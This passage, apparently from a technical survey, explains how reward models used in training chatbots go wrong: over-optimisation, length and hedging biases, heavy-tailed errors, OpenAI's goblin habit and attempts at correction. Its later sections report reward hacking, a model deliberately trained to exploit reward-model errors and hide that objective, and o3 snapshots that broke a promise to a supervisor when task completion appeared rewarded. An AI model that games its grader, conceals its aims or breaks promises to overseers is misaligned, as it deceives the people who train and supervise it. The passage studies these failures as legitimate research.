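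Liu and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which gives separate scores for correctness and verbosity, using the short and detailed versions of right and wrong answers in RM-Bench. The correctness score should ideally depend only on whether the answer is right, and the verbosity score only on its style. The scores did this reasonably well for safety, where the wrong answers contained harmful content. In mathematics and code, however, the correctness score often failed to distinguish right answers from subtly wrong ones.

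In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report better results with a newer design. They had two language models, GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-4.1-flash, rate 20,000 answers for accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to context. They then fitted five simple formulas, one for each quality, to predict the average ratings from a reward model's activations, and used the plain average of the five predictions as the overall score. When they deliberately damaged one quality in an answer, the score for that quality fell the most.

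That is good evidence that the five scores measure different things, but weaker evidence that they measure what people mean by the five words, because the targets were ratings by language models. The definitions also overlap, since accuracy includes consistency with the material supplied and fidelity includes preserving its nuances.

### What each search can find

The methods need different access and have different blind spots:

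| Method | What the auditor needs | What it finds best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing and checking | Scores for rewritten answers | Specific features on particular topics | Faults that the judge shares or doesn't mind |
| Written rubric | Scores for many pairs of answers | The main criteria and how they trade off | Features that are rare in the sample |
| Every one-word answer | Scores for the whole list of tokens | Extreme scores, and differences between models | Anything that takes a sentence to express |
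| Sparse autoencoder | A copy of the network | Influences on the score that nobody has named | Influences that its features don't capture |
| Named sub-scores | A reward model designed to have them | Which of the named qualities raised a score | Any quality without a score of its own |

Triple spacing shows how much the choice matters. ARGO would probably have missed it, because ordinary answers don't have triple spaces and a rubric can fit the reward model's choices without mentioning them. Testing single words would also have missed it, because they have no spaces between them to vary. A sparse autoencoder might contain a feature for odd spacing, but researchers would notice it only if they examined texts with odd spacing. But Wang's search would be unlikely to reveal that a reward model tends to score "freedom" above "love", because a judge has no reason to dislike either word.

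The first three methods need only scores, so a company could let outside auditors use them without handing over the network. Auditors would still need people, or the company's written instructions, to decide which findings are faults, because a preference for short refusals might be a mistake in one product but required in another.

How much a fault matters also depends on whether the policy ever produces the feature. Triple spaces never appeared in the answers that Wang and colleagues sampled, so training might never reinforce them. Unsourced quotations appeared in 1.6% of the answers about invented events. At that rate, a hundred such answers have about an 80% chance of including at least one unsourced quotation, which the reward model would favour.

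## What training does with a reward model's errors

A reward model's error does harm only if training leads the policy to exploit it. The fourth premise is that if the model's scores match raters' preferences on the sampled comparisons, they also match them on the answers that training produces. Training makes this premise less likely to hold, because it makes answers the reward model scores too highly more common and moves the policy towards answers unlike the ones raters compared.

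### How a small gap grows

Suppose the starting policy gives two answers equally often, and the reward model scores the worse one 0.5 higher. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, that gap predicts that 62% of raters would choose the worse answer, so a slight lean in the labels or a modest error by the network could produce it. With β = 0.1, the formula for the best policy turns the gap into final odds of e^5, or about 148 to 1, so the policy gives the worse answer more than 99% of the time. The same arithmetic applies when the gap favours the better answer, which is why training can improve a chatbot.

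A reward model can also wrongly score answers that hardly ever appear before training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers, one of them a rare trick. The table takes its figures for quality and starting frequency from the paper, but the scores are invented.

| | Clear answer | Vague answer | Trick answer | Average score | Average quality |
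|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | | |
| Score | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | | |
| Frequency before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Frequency with β = 0.1 | 80% | 11% | 9% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Frequency with β = 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.69 | 0.47 |

The reward model would correctly rank 92% of pairs of different answers drawn from the starting policy, because the only answer it overrates seldom appears. Light training mostly replaces vague answers with clear ones, which raises quality. Harder training leaves few vague answers to replace, so it starts replacing clear answers with the trick. The reward model's scores haven't changed, but nearly every pair of different answers now includes the trick, and it ranks nearly all of those pairs wrongly.

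An imperfect reward doesn't always produce this rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis in which quality can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on where the reward's errors lie.

### When raters' approval fell

OpenAI observed the rise and fall with human judges in an early project on summarising Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained several policies against one reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with the posters' own.

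Light training improved the summaries. With harder training, the reward model predicted higher and higher approval, but the raters' actual approval fell. Eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences, as in the last row of the table above.

The reward model in this test was an early version, and the project succeeded overall. Raters preferred the best final policy's summaries to the original writers' own about 65% of the time, even after the researchers adjusted for length. The team also optimised for ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the learned rewards, so a learned reward model can be optimised further than a crude formula before quality falls.

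The reward model's preference for length was visible even without training a policy against it. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues did not test whether this preference for length caused the fall in approval.

### Measuring the whole curve

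Tracing such a curve in detail takes far more human judgements than a research team can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They treated its scores as the truth and used this reference reward to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models on those labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and optimised policies against each of them. At every stage, they could score the results with the reference reward.

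They measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N, the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of 5.9 and a d of about 2.4. If the starting policy's reference reward is set to zero, these formulas fit the results:

best-of-N: reference reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: reference reward = d(α − β log d)

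Here β is a fitted number, not the strength of the KL penalty. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β how fast the reward model's errors reduce it. The curve peaks where its slope is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-N and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the reference reward for best-of-N peaks at d = 2, where it is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. Reaching that peak takes about 147 answers per prompt. The gain would vanish at d = 4, but getting there would take about 24 million answers per prompt, which is too many for best-of-N to reach the worst of the decline in practice.

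Reinforcement learning has no such protection, because the policy keeps changing for as long as training continues. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the reference reward peaks at 1.8 when d = e^1.5, or about 4.5, which is a KL divergence of 20. By a divergence of 148, the reference reward has fallen back to where it started.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results only up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning is less secure because it implies an infinitely steep gain at the start, which they acknowledge can't be right. They found no satisfactory formula for the learned reward models' own scores.

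A similar decline appears in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied direct preference optimisation and related methods, measuring quality by GPT-4's choices. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted those results, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve.

### Model size, data and the KL penalty

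Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before quality fell. For reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same at every size, while β shrank as the models grew. Because β appears in an exponent, even a modest change in it has a large effect. In the invented example, cutting β from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the peak from 1.8 to 3.1 and moves it from a divergence of 20 to 106.

More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training a reward model on the same 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once barely reduced its loss on held-out comparisons, from 0.686 to 0.684 (guessing gives 0.693), while training on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies mathematically how far a policy can safely move with a given number of comparisons,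 which is still an open question.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the reward model more. It wrote better answers from the start and gained less from training, but its reference reward peaked at nearly the same divergence from the initial policy.

The KL penalty did less than its usual justification suggests. At any given distance from the starting policy, the reference reward was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, as ending the run early would. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

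They also estimated the benefit of collecting fresh labels during training. If a developer retrains the reward model k times at equal distances, the formula predicts an additional reward of βd log k, so going from one reward model to two would add as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise describes research in which repeated retraining slowed over-optimisation but helped less each time.

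### Why quality falls

If a reward model's errors were purely random, training on its scores would still improve answers, but by less than the scores suggest. Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's quality and an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and the same variance. An answer that scores 2 then has an expected quality of 1, and an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. On average, half of any gain in score is a gain in quality, and the other half is error.

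A decline requires errors that get worse as training changes the policy. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, a reward model can learn that longer is always better, and nothing in those comparisons corrects this once the policy's answers are far longer than any the raters saw. Gao and colleagues think failures of this kind are mainly responsible for the β term.

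They also print the answers that best-of-N selected for a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water?

| Answers to choose from | Answer selected | Learned score | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A description of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

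The small reward model stopped picking the right answer once it had enough answers to choose from. The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, so results on a single question can rise and fall like this.

The riddle also exposes a weakness of the method, because the reference reward model scored "pothole" above "sponge", and the experiment treats such errors as truth. The reference model's labels were also perfectly consistent, unlike people's. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that the set-up leaves out any gap between labels and intent, such as when raters choose answers that only look right. The fitted curves therefore measure only the damage a reward model adds beyond any caused by flawed labels. The learned reward models and the reference model also came from the same family of language models, so they may have shared errors that the experiment could not detect.

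### Reward models that agree until training begins

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested at Google whether reward models with the same labels and the same accuracy lead to similar policies, as they would if the labels determined a reward model's behaviour on new answers. They trained five copies of a small language model, T5, from scratch, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting values and the text it is trained on. They then turned each copy into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, making 25 reward models for each task and model size.

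The 25 reward models were nearly indistinguishable on held-out comparisons. On chatbot answers, those of the largest size averaged 69.2% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two reward models built on different copies each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Reinforcement learning widened the disagreement, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Each policy was learning to exploit the peculiarities of its own reward model, and no held-out test could have shown which reward model's peculiarities were less harmful.

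One remedy this disagreement suggests is to score each answer with several reward models and combine the results. In a best-of-N test on summaries, the summaries chosen by single reward models beat those of the untrained policy 85.3% of the time on average. A group of five reward models built on the same copy of T5 reached 87.3%, and a group built on five different copies reached 90%. In reinforcement learning, groups built on different copies also suffered least from over-optimisation.

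Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces only the errors they don't share. Suppose five reward models each overrate lists by 0.3 and also make independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging their scores cuts the standard deviation to 0.22, but the average still overrates lists by 0.3. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that as a group of reward models grows, the trained policy approaches the one that is best for the group's average reward, including any error in that average.

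Eisenstein and colleagues found several such shared errors. In the training comparisons, about 8% of chatbot answers contained lists, among both the answers raters preferred and those they rejected. After training against the group of five, about half of the policy's answers contained lists. Summaries doubled in length, although raters had preferred only slightly longer ones. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Every reward model in the group gave higher scores to these changes, so a developer who took agreement as a sign of reliability would have seen no warning.

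The results also depended on the judge. The main judge was a larger reward model trained on the same labels. PaLM 2, a separate language model that had not seen the labels, detected more over-optimisation in the policies trained by reinforcement learning. A judge trained on the same data as the reward model can evidently share enough of its errors to miss some of the over-optimisation.

### Rare errors of enormous size

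Developers rely on the KL penalty to keep a policy near answers that the reward model scores accurately. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely when some of the reward model's errors are extremely large.

They treat each score as the sum of true quality and an error. The tail of the distribution matters, meaning how quickly very high values become rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t, as it does for financial returns. Extreme values are far rarer in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution.

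By the theorem, if the scores of the starting policy's answers have a heavy tail, some policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score while keeping its KL divergence from the starting policy as close to zero as one likes. If true quality has a light tail, such a policy is no better than the starting one. It behaves normally almost all the time but very rarely gives an answer whose score contains a huge error.

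If a policy gives certain answers with probability p, and the starting policy gave them with a much smaller probability q, its divergence from the starting policy is about p × ln(p/q). A policy could add at least 10 points to its average score by giving, with probability 10/t, answers whose error exceeds t.

| Size of error, t | How often the policy uses it | KL divergence with a heavy tail (q = 1/t³) | KL divergence with a light tail (q = e^−t) |
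|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the penalty for the same gain shrinks as the errors get bigger and rarer. With the light tail, it stays at about 10, so the penalty works as intended. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality and error are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

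The researchers tested the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a language model, the larger model's scores looked roughly normal. The evidence from random strings of tokens was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high scores, but the best one they found was useless to a policy because producing it 1% of the time would result in a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and results from two reward models are weak evidence about others.

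If light tails are typical, independence is the condition most likely to fail. In an example based on one from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but its scores for middling ones have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but selecting for ever higher scores still leaves average quality within one standard deviation of where it started, because nearly all the top scores go to middling answers with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues think that a dependence between error and quality explains why Gao's team saw reference rewards fall.

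The theorem proves only that a harmful policy with a tiny divergence exists, and ordinary training may never find it. Capping the score also rules out such a policy, but a cap can distort the reward where large differences are real. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a penalty based on Rényi divergence, another measure of distance between distributions, limits how far scores can rise for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

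### OpenAI's goblins

A small error in one reward can spread through several generations of a product, as happened at OpenAI. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff were checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked them to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look alarming at the time.

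The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy came with instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

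The instructions explained part of this. To find out whether training had contributed, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. OpenAI calls it a reward signal and doesn't specify whether a learned reward model, a rubric grader or something else produced the scores.

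Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as creature words became more common under those instructions, their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the instructions. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred to those samples. An auditor who looked only at the rewards used for ordinary conversations could have found nothing wrong with them.

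The habit then entered the training data. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for later training, and a search of the examples used for GPT-5.5 found many containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The search also turned up "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Each round of reuse could make the words more likely in the next outputs, even with no further reward for them.

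OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less after the personality was gone. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them.

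The evidence for the reward's role is good but not conclusive. The 76.2% figure is the share of datasets in which the reward favoured creature words, and doesn't measure how strongly it favoured them. The outputs compared were not matched pairs, so those with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. OpenAI describes no training run that removed only this reward. Still, the concentration in one personality, the scores and the timing all suggest that the reward played a role.

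Mentions of goblins are easy to count and mostly harmless. A slight rise in unwarranted confidence could spread in the same way, and searching for a single word wouldn't detect it. When GPT-4o began flattering users in April 2025, OpenAI likewise found the cause only after release.

### Whether a policy can aim at the reward itself

In all these cases, training reinforces behavior that scored well and the policy repeats it, which doesn't require the policy to represent the reward. A policy might instead learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, even when it conflicts with what users or developers want.

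In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately trained such a policy at Anthropic. They invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as favouring recipes with chocolate or penalising advice to see a doctor. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on fake articles, memos and abstracts that described these errors as established facts, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them and removed any example to which the other five applied.

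The finished model also exploited the five errors it had never been rewarded for exploiting. When a news article in the prompt described a completely new error, the model was more likely to exploit it than to cater to a similar quirk attributed to a group such as mathematicians. The same training produced much less of this behaviour without the fake documents. Besides 47 separate habits, the model had therefore learned to use information about what reward models favour.

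Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar result with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Their version generalised to the held-out errors when they trained it on pairs of high- and low-reward answers, but not when they trained it only to imitate high-reward answers.

The Anthropic team had also trained its model to conceal the objective, and asked four teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, one after 90 minutes. The fourth could only talk to the model and failed after more than 70 hours of combined work. The data may have made the task unrealistically easy, because it contained documents that spelled out the errors. In a real case, that information could be scattered across millions of texts.

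This experiment shows that a language model can learn to aim at the reward, but not that one would do so without being taught. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research looked for this tendency in ordinary training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader's preferences. The grader can be a reward model, an automatic test or any other process that scores the output.

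Normal behaviour can't reveal this, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows the developer act alike whenever the two want the same thing. The researchers therefore made them disagree. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The measure of reward-seeking is

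gap = how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy uses it

where the style is the one that the grader prefers in the first copy's documents. A model that cares only about users would have a negative gap. To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

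They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken during a long run of reinforcement learning meant to improve capabilities. On average across 14 coding tests, the snapshots favored the grader increasingly often as training went on. Results changed little in comparisons without the grader, such as users against leadership.

Another test concerned the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then complete its task only by breaking the promise.

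| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards completing tasks | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late snapshot's honesty therefore depended mostly on whether honesty appeared to be rewarded. A developer who tested it where honesty appeared to be rewarded would have judged it trustworthy.

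These snapshots had received no safety training, and users never interacted with them. The documents about coding style described an automatic code grader, not a reward model trained on raters' choices, so the results may not carry over to the conversations that RLHF usually shapes. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and they can't rule out that something else in the documents favoured one side.

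Training on outright cheating had a larger effect. Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on programming tests. The trained model's average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. A second model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less. This matched Redwood's impression that the second model had learned the cheating less fully, according to the accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026).

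Models with no such special training also show signs of something similar. Anthropic reported that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found traces of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Awareness alone doesn't show that a model acts to please the grader, but Anthropic also found that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

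If reward-seeking becomes common, a reward model's errors will be harder to contain. An ordinary policy must happen to produce an answer that the reward model scores too highly before training can reinforce that answer, but a reward-seeking policy could exploit an error it had learned about only from text, such as a published audit of reward models.

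## Whether faults can be removed, and how one would know

A developer who finds a fault in a reward model can collect new labels and retrain it, or try to correct the existing model's scores, which is cheaper. The developer can easily show that a correction changes the scores as intended, but showing that it leads to a better chatbot is much harder.

### Subtracting a direction

Fein and colleagues tried to remove the faults they had measured from the networks themselves. They worked with the activations in the last layer, from which the reward model calculates its score. To find the pattern that represents hedging, they ran the reward model on identical answers with and without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They averaged the activations for each group, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p. For each new answer, they then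 removed the part of its activations h that lies along p:

corrected h = h − (p · h) p

Here p · h means multiplying the matching entries of p and h and adding the results. With two activations instead of thousands, suppose p is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (2, 1). Then p · h is 1.2 + 0.8, or 2, and the corrected activations are h − 2p, which is (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6), or (0.8, −0.6). These have no component along p, so the final layer can no longer use that direction to penalise hedging.

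This worked well for hedging. Adding hesitant words to the correct answer had reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 points, and the loss fell to almost zero. Skywork-Llama-8B's near-universal preference for direct answers also weakened and now varied with whether it ranked the answers correctly. It preferred the direct version of the correct answer on 65% of the exam questions it ranked correctly and 34% of those it got wrong.

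For length, the researchers again measured how often each reward model scored a correct mathematics solution above a wrong one.

| Reward model | Correct answer is short, before → after | Correct answer is long, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
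| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

Three of the newer models improved substantially on long answers and lost almost nothing on short ones. DeBERTa no longer favours length, but that preference was all that had helped it pick correct answers, so it now does slightly worse than guessing. On multiple-choice mathematics, the correction for position reduced the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions from 27.7 to 4.3 points but left Skywork-Llama-8B's at about 7.6.

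Subtraction can also remove useful information. In the test with labels of low, medium and high confidence, full subtraction raised the correlation between Skywork-Qwen-8B's preferred label and its correctness from 0.18 to 0.39, but cut Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. Subtracting half left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation unchanged. A developer therefore needs questions with known answers to choose how much to subtract.

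Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, after the length correction, the position correction or a combination of several corrections, and didn't change after the hedging correction. The team's statistical test rules out only losses of five points or more, and five points is about the gap between first and fifth place on the benchmark's leaderboard.

The researchers also tested the length correction in best-of-64 selection, which is closer to how developers use reward models. On mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa, and no other model changed by more than 0.2 points. For general requests, they used a direction fitted to such requests, and a judge that adjusts for length preferred the corrected model's choices for four of the five reward models. The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B, whose corrected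 choices won only 46% of the time, even though it had gained the most in the table above.

### Why agreement is harder to remove

The same method failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues calculated a direction from answers that agreed with a user's suggestion and answers that did not, then subtracted it. On a set of reasoning tasks, this reduced how often Skywork-Qwen-8B sided with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions that the model got wrong by itself, it also reduced how often a correct suggestion led to the right answer, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On mathematics, AllenAI-Llama-8B got worse in both respects. It sided with wrong suggestions more often (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and benefited from correct ones far less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%).

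The likely reason is that these networks represent agreement in much the same way whether or not the user is right. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the activations to tell the two cases apart. These scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while classifiers separating hedged answers from direct ones scored between 0.81 and 1.00. Hedging is visible in the wording, but whether agreement is a mistake depends on the facts, so subtracting a single direction removes both kinds of agreement.

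### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

Even a correction that works on the reward model may have side effects in training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy against Skywork-Llama-8B, subtracting a charge for length from each score:

reward = score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

The researchers ran training four times at each penalty strength (λ = 0, 4 and 8). As the penalty rose, the average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, and accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions didn't change. But accuracy on trivia questions without listed options fell from 56% to 41%. The policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Training without the penalty left all these measures unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage.

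Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where correcting for one unintended feature leads training to exploit another. For example, a length penalty also discourages hedging, because hedging takes extra words, and many reward models already score confident answers higher.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the length penalty did harm. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points, while trivia accuracy fell by 15. Shorter answers may also have left the policy less room to recall facts, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The penalty may also have been an overcorrection from the start, because this reward model had little length preference to correct. Fein and colleagues had found only a weak correlation (0.13) between its scores and length among answers to the same general request, and it already tended to give lower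 scores to long correct solutions in mathematics.

Length also correlates with other features. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Replies that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. A length penalty could therefore in principle encourage sycophancy, but it had no clear effect on sycophancy in the training runs.

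### Why a fixed set of answers can't settle the question

A developer would usually check a correction by rescoring a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this check can give the same result whether the correction removes a fault, moves it to another feature, or goes too far. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

A small example based on their proof shows how. Suppose a reward model adds up three features of an answer, each measured in standard deviations:

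score = length + confidence + quality

Only quality matters, so length and confidence are unintended features. The correction removes length from the sum. In the fixed set, where the three features are unrelated, this lowers the correlation between score and length from 0.58 to zero and raises the correlation between score and quality from 0.58 to 0.71. The correction looks like a success by both measures.

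Training, however, starts from a policy in whose answers the features may be related. If the features are normally distributed, the best policy under the usual objective moves the average of each feature by

shift = (sum of the rewarded features' correlations with that feature) / β

where a feature's correlation with itself is 1. Rewarding length therefore also increases anything that tends to accompany length in the policy's answers, and deleting length from the score removes that effect. The table uses β = 1 and correlations of 0.5 or −0.5. It compares a policy trained on the original score with one trained on the corrected score.

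| In the starting policy, longer answers tend to be | Shift in confidence, original → corrected | Shift in quality, original → corrected | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| worse, and equally confident | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Fault removed |
| better, and less confident | 0.5 → 1.0 | 1.5 → 1.0 | Fault moved to confidence |
| better, and equally confident | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.5 → 1.0 | Overcorrection |

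In the second row, the reward for length had been holding down confidence, because this policy's longer answers contain more hedging. It had also been raising quality, because the longer answers are better. The correction removes both effects. The developer could not have foreseen this from the fixed set, because its answers and scores are identical in all three cases.

### What the proof assumes

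The proof changes the starting policy but keeps the fixed set the same. The result then follows almost immediately, because a test can't detect something that none of its data reflect. But the set-up matches common practice, since a public benchmark gives each reward model one score regardless of which policy a developer later trains. It also fits the finding by Malik and colleagues that reward models with excellent benchmark scores did poorly when used to train a policy from another family.

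The result no longer holds if the audited answers come from the starting policy. A developer who knows β can then weight each answer by exp(score / β) to estimate what the trained policy will do, as Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge. But this estimate is unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely gives. If the starting policy produces a trick once in 10,000 answers, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of missing it.

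Their definition of a moved fault is also broader than the name suggests, because it counts any change in another unintended feature, including a reduction. In the proof's own example, the correction reduces the second unintended feature while quality falls. The table above reverses the direction of the second feature's change, so that confidence rises, and the theorem holds either way. But a developer who applied the definition literally would sometimes report a welcome side effect as a moved fault.

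The definition also uses only averages, so it would miss a policy that became too confident on medical questions and too hesitant on legal ones. The proof relies on simple scores and normally distributed features to show that such cases exist, but it can't show how common they are.

### Evidence that would be enough

In a second theorem, Lamparth and colleagues show how a developer could tell these cases apart. The developer optimises one policy against the original reward and another against the corrected one, then compares their answers, measuring true quality and every unintended feature. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, but the measurements are difficult in practice. Someone has to judge the quality of new answers, which is the problem reward models were meant to solve, and no list of unintended features is complete. The researchers accept that a good result rules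 out a moved fault only among the features measured.

They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with starting policies from two different families. The test can use either best-of-N selection or a short training run. They also recommend reporting how much the correction changes the overall size of the scores, because halving every score has the same effect as doubling β.

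When Fein and colleagues removed the hedging direction from one of the Skywork reward models, the average gap between its scores for better and worse answers on RewardBench 2 fell from 20.2 to 5.2. If the developer kept the same β and didn't rescale the scores, training would change the policy much less, roughly as if β had almost quadrupled. The policy might show fewer faults for that reason alone.

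Lamparth and colleagues looked for this kind of evidence in 30 published papers on correcting such faults, and none reported enough to show that a fault was gone. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though sometimes this appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the method. Twelve reported that the policy had improved, but not what happened to a stated list of other features. The other 13 didn't measure the policy's quality at all. None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence, which a length correction is likely to change.

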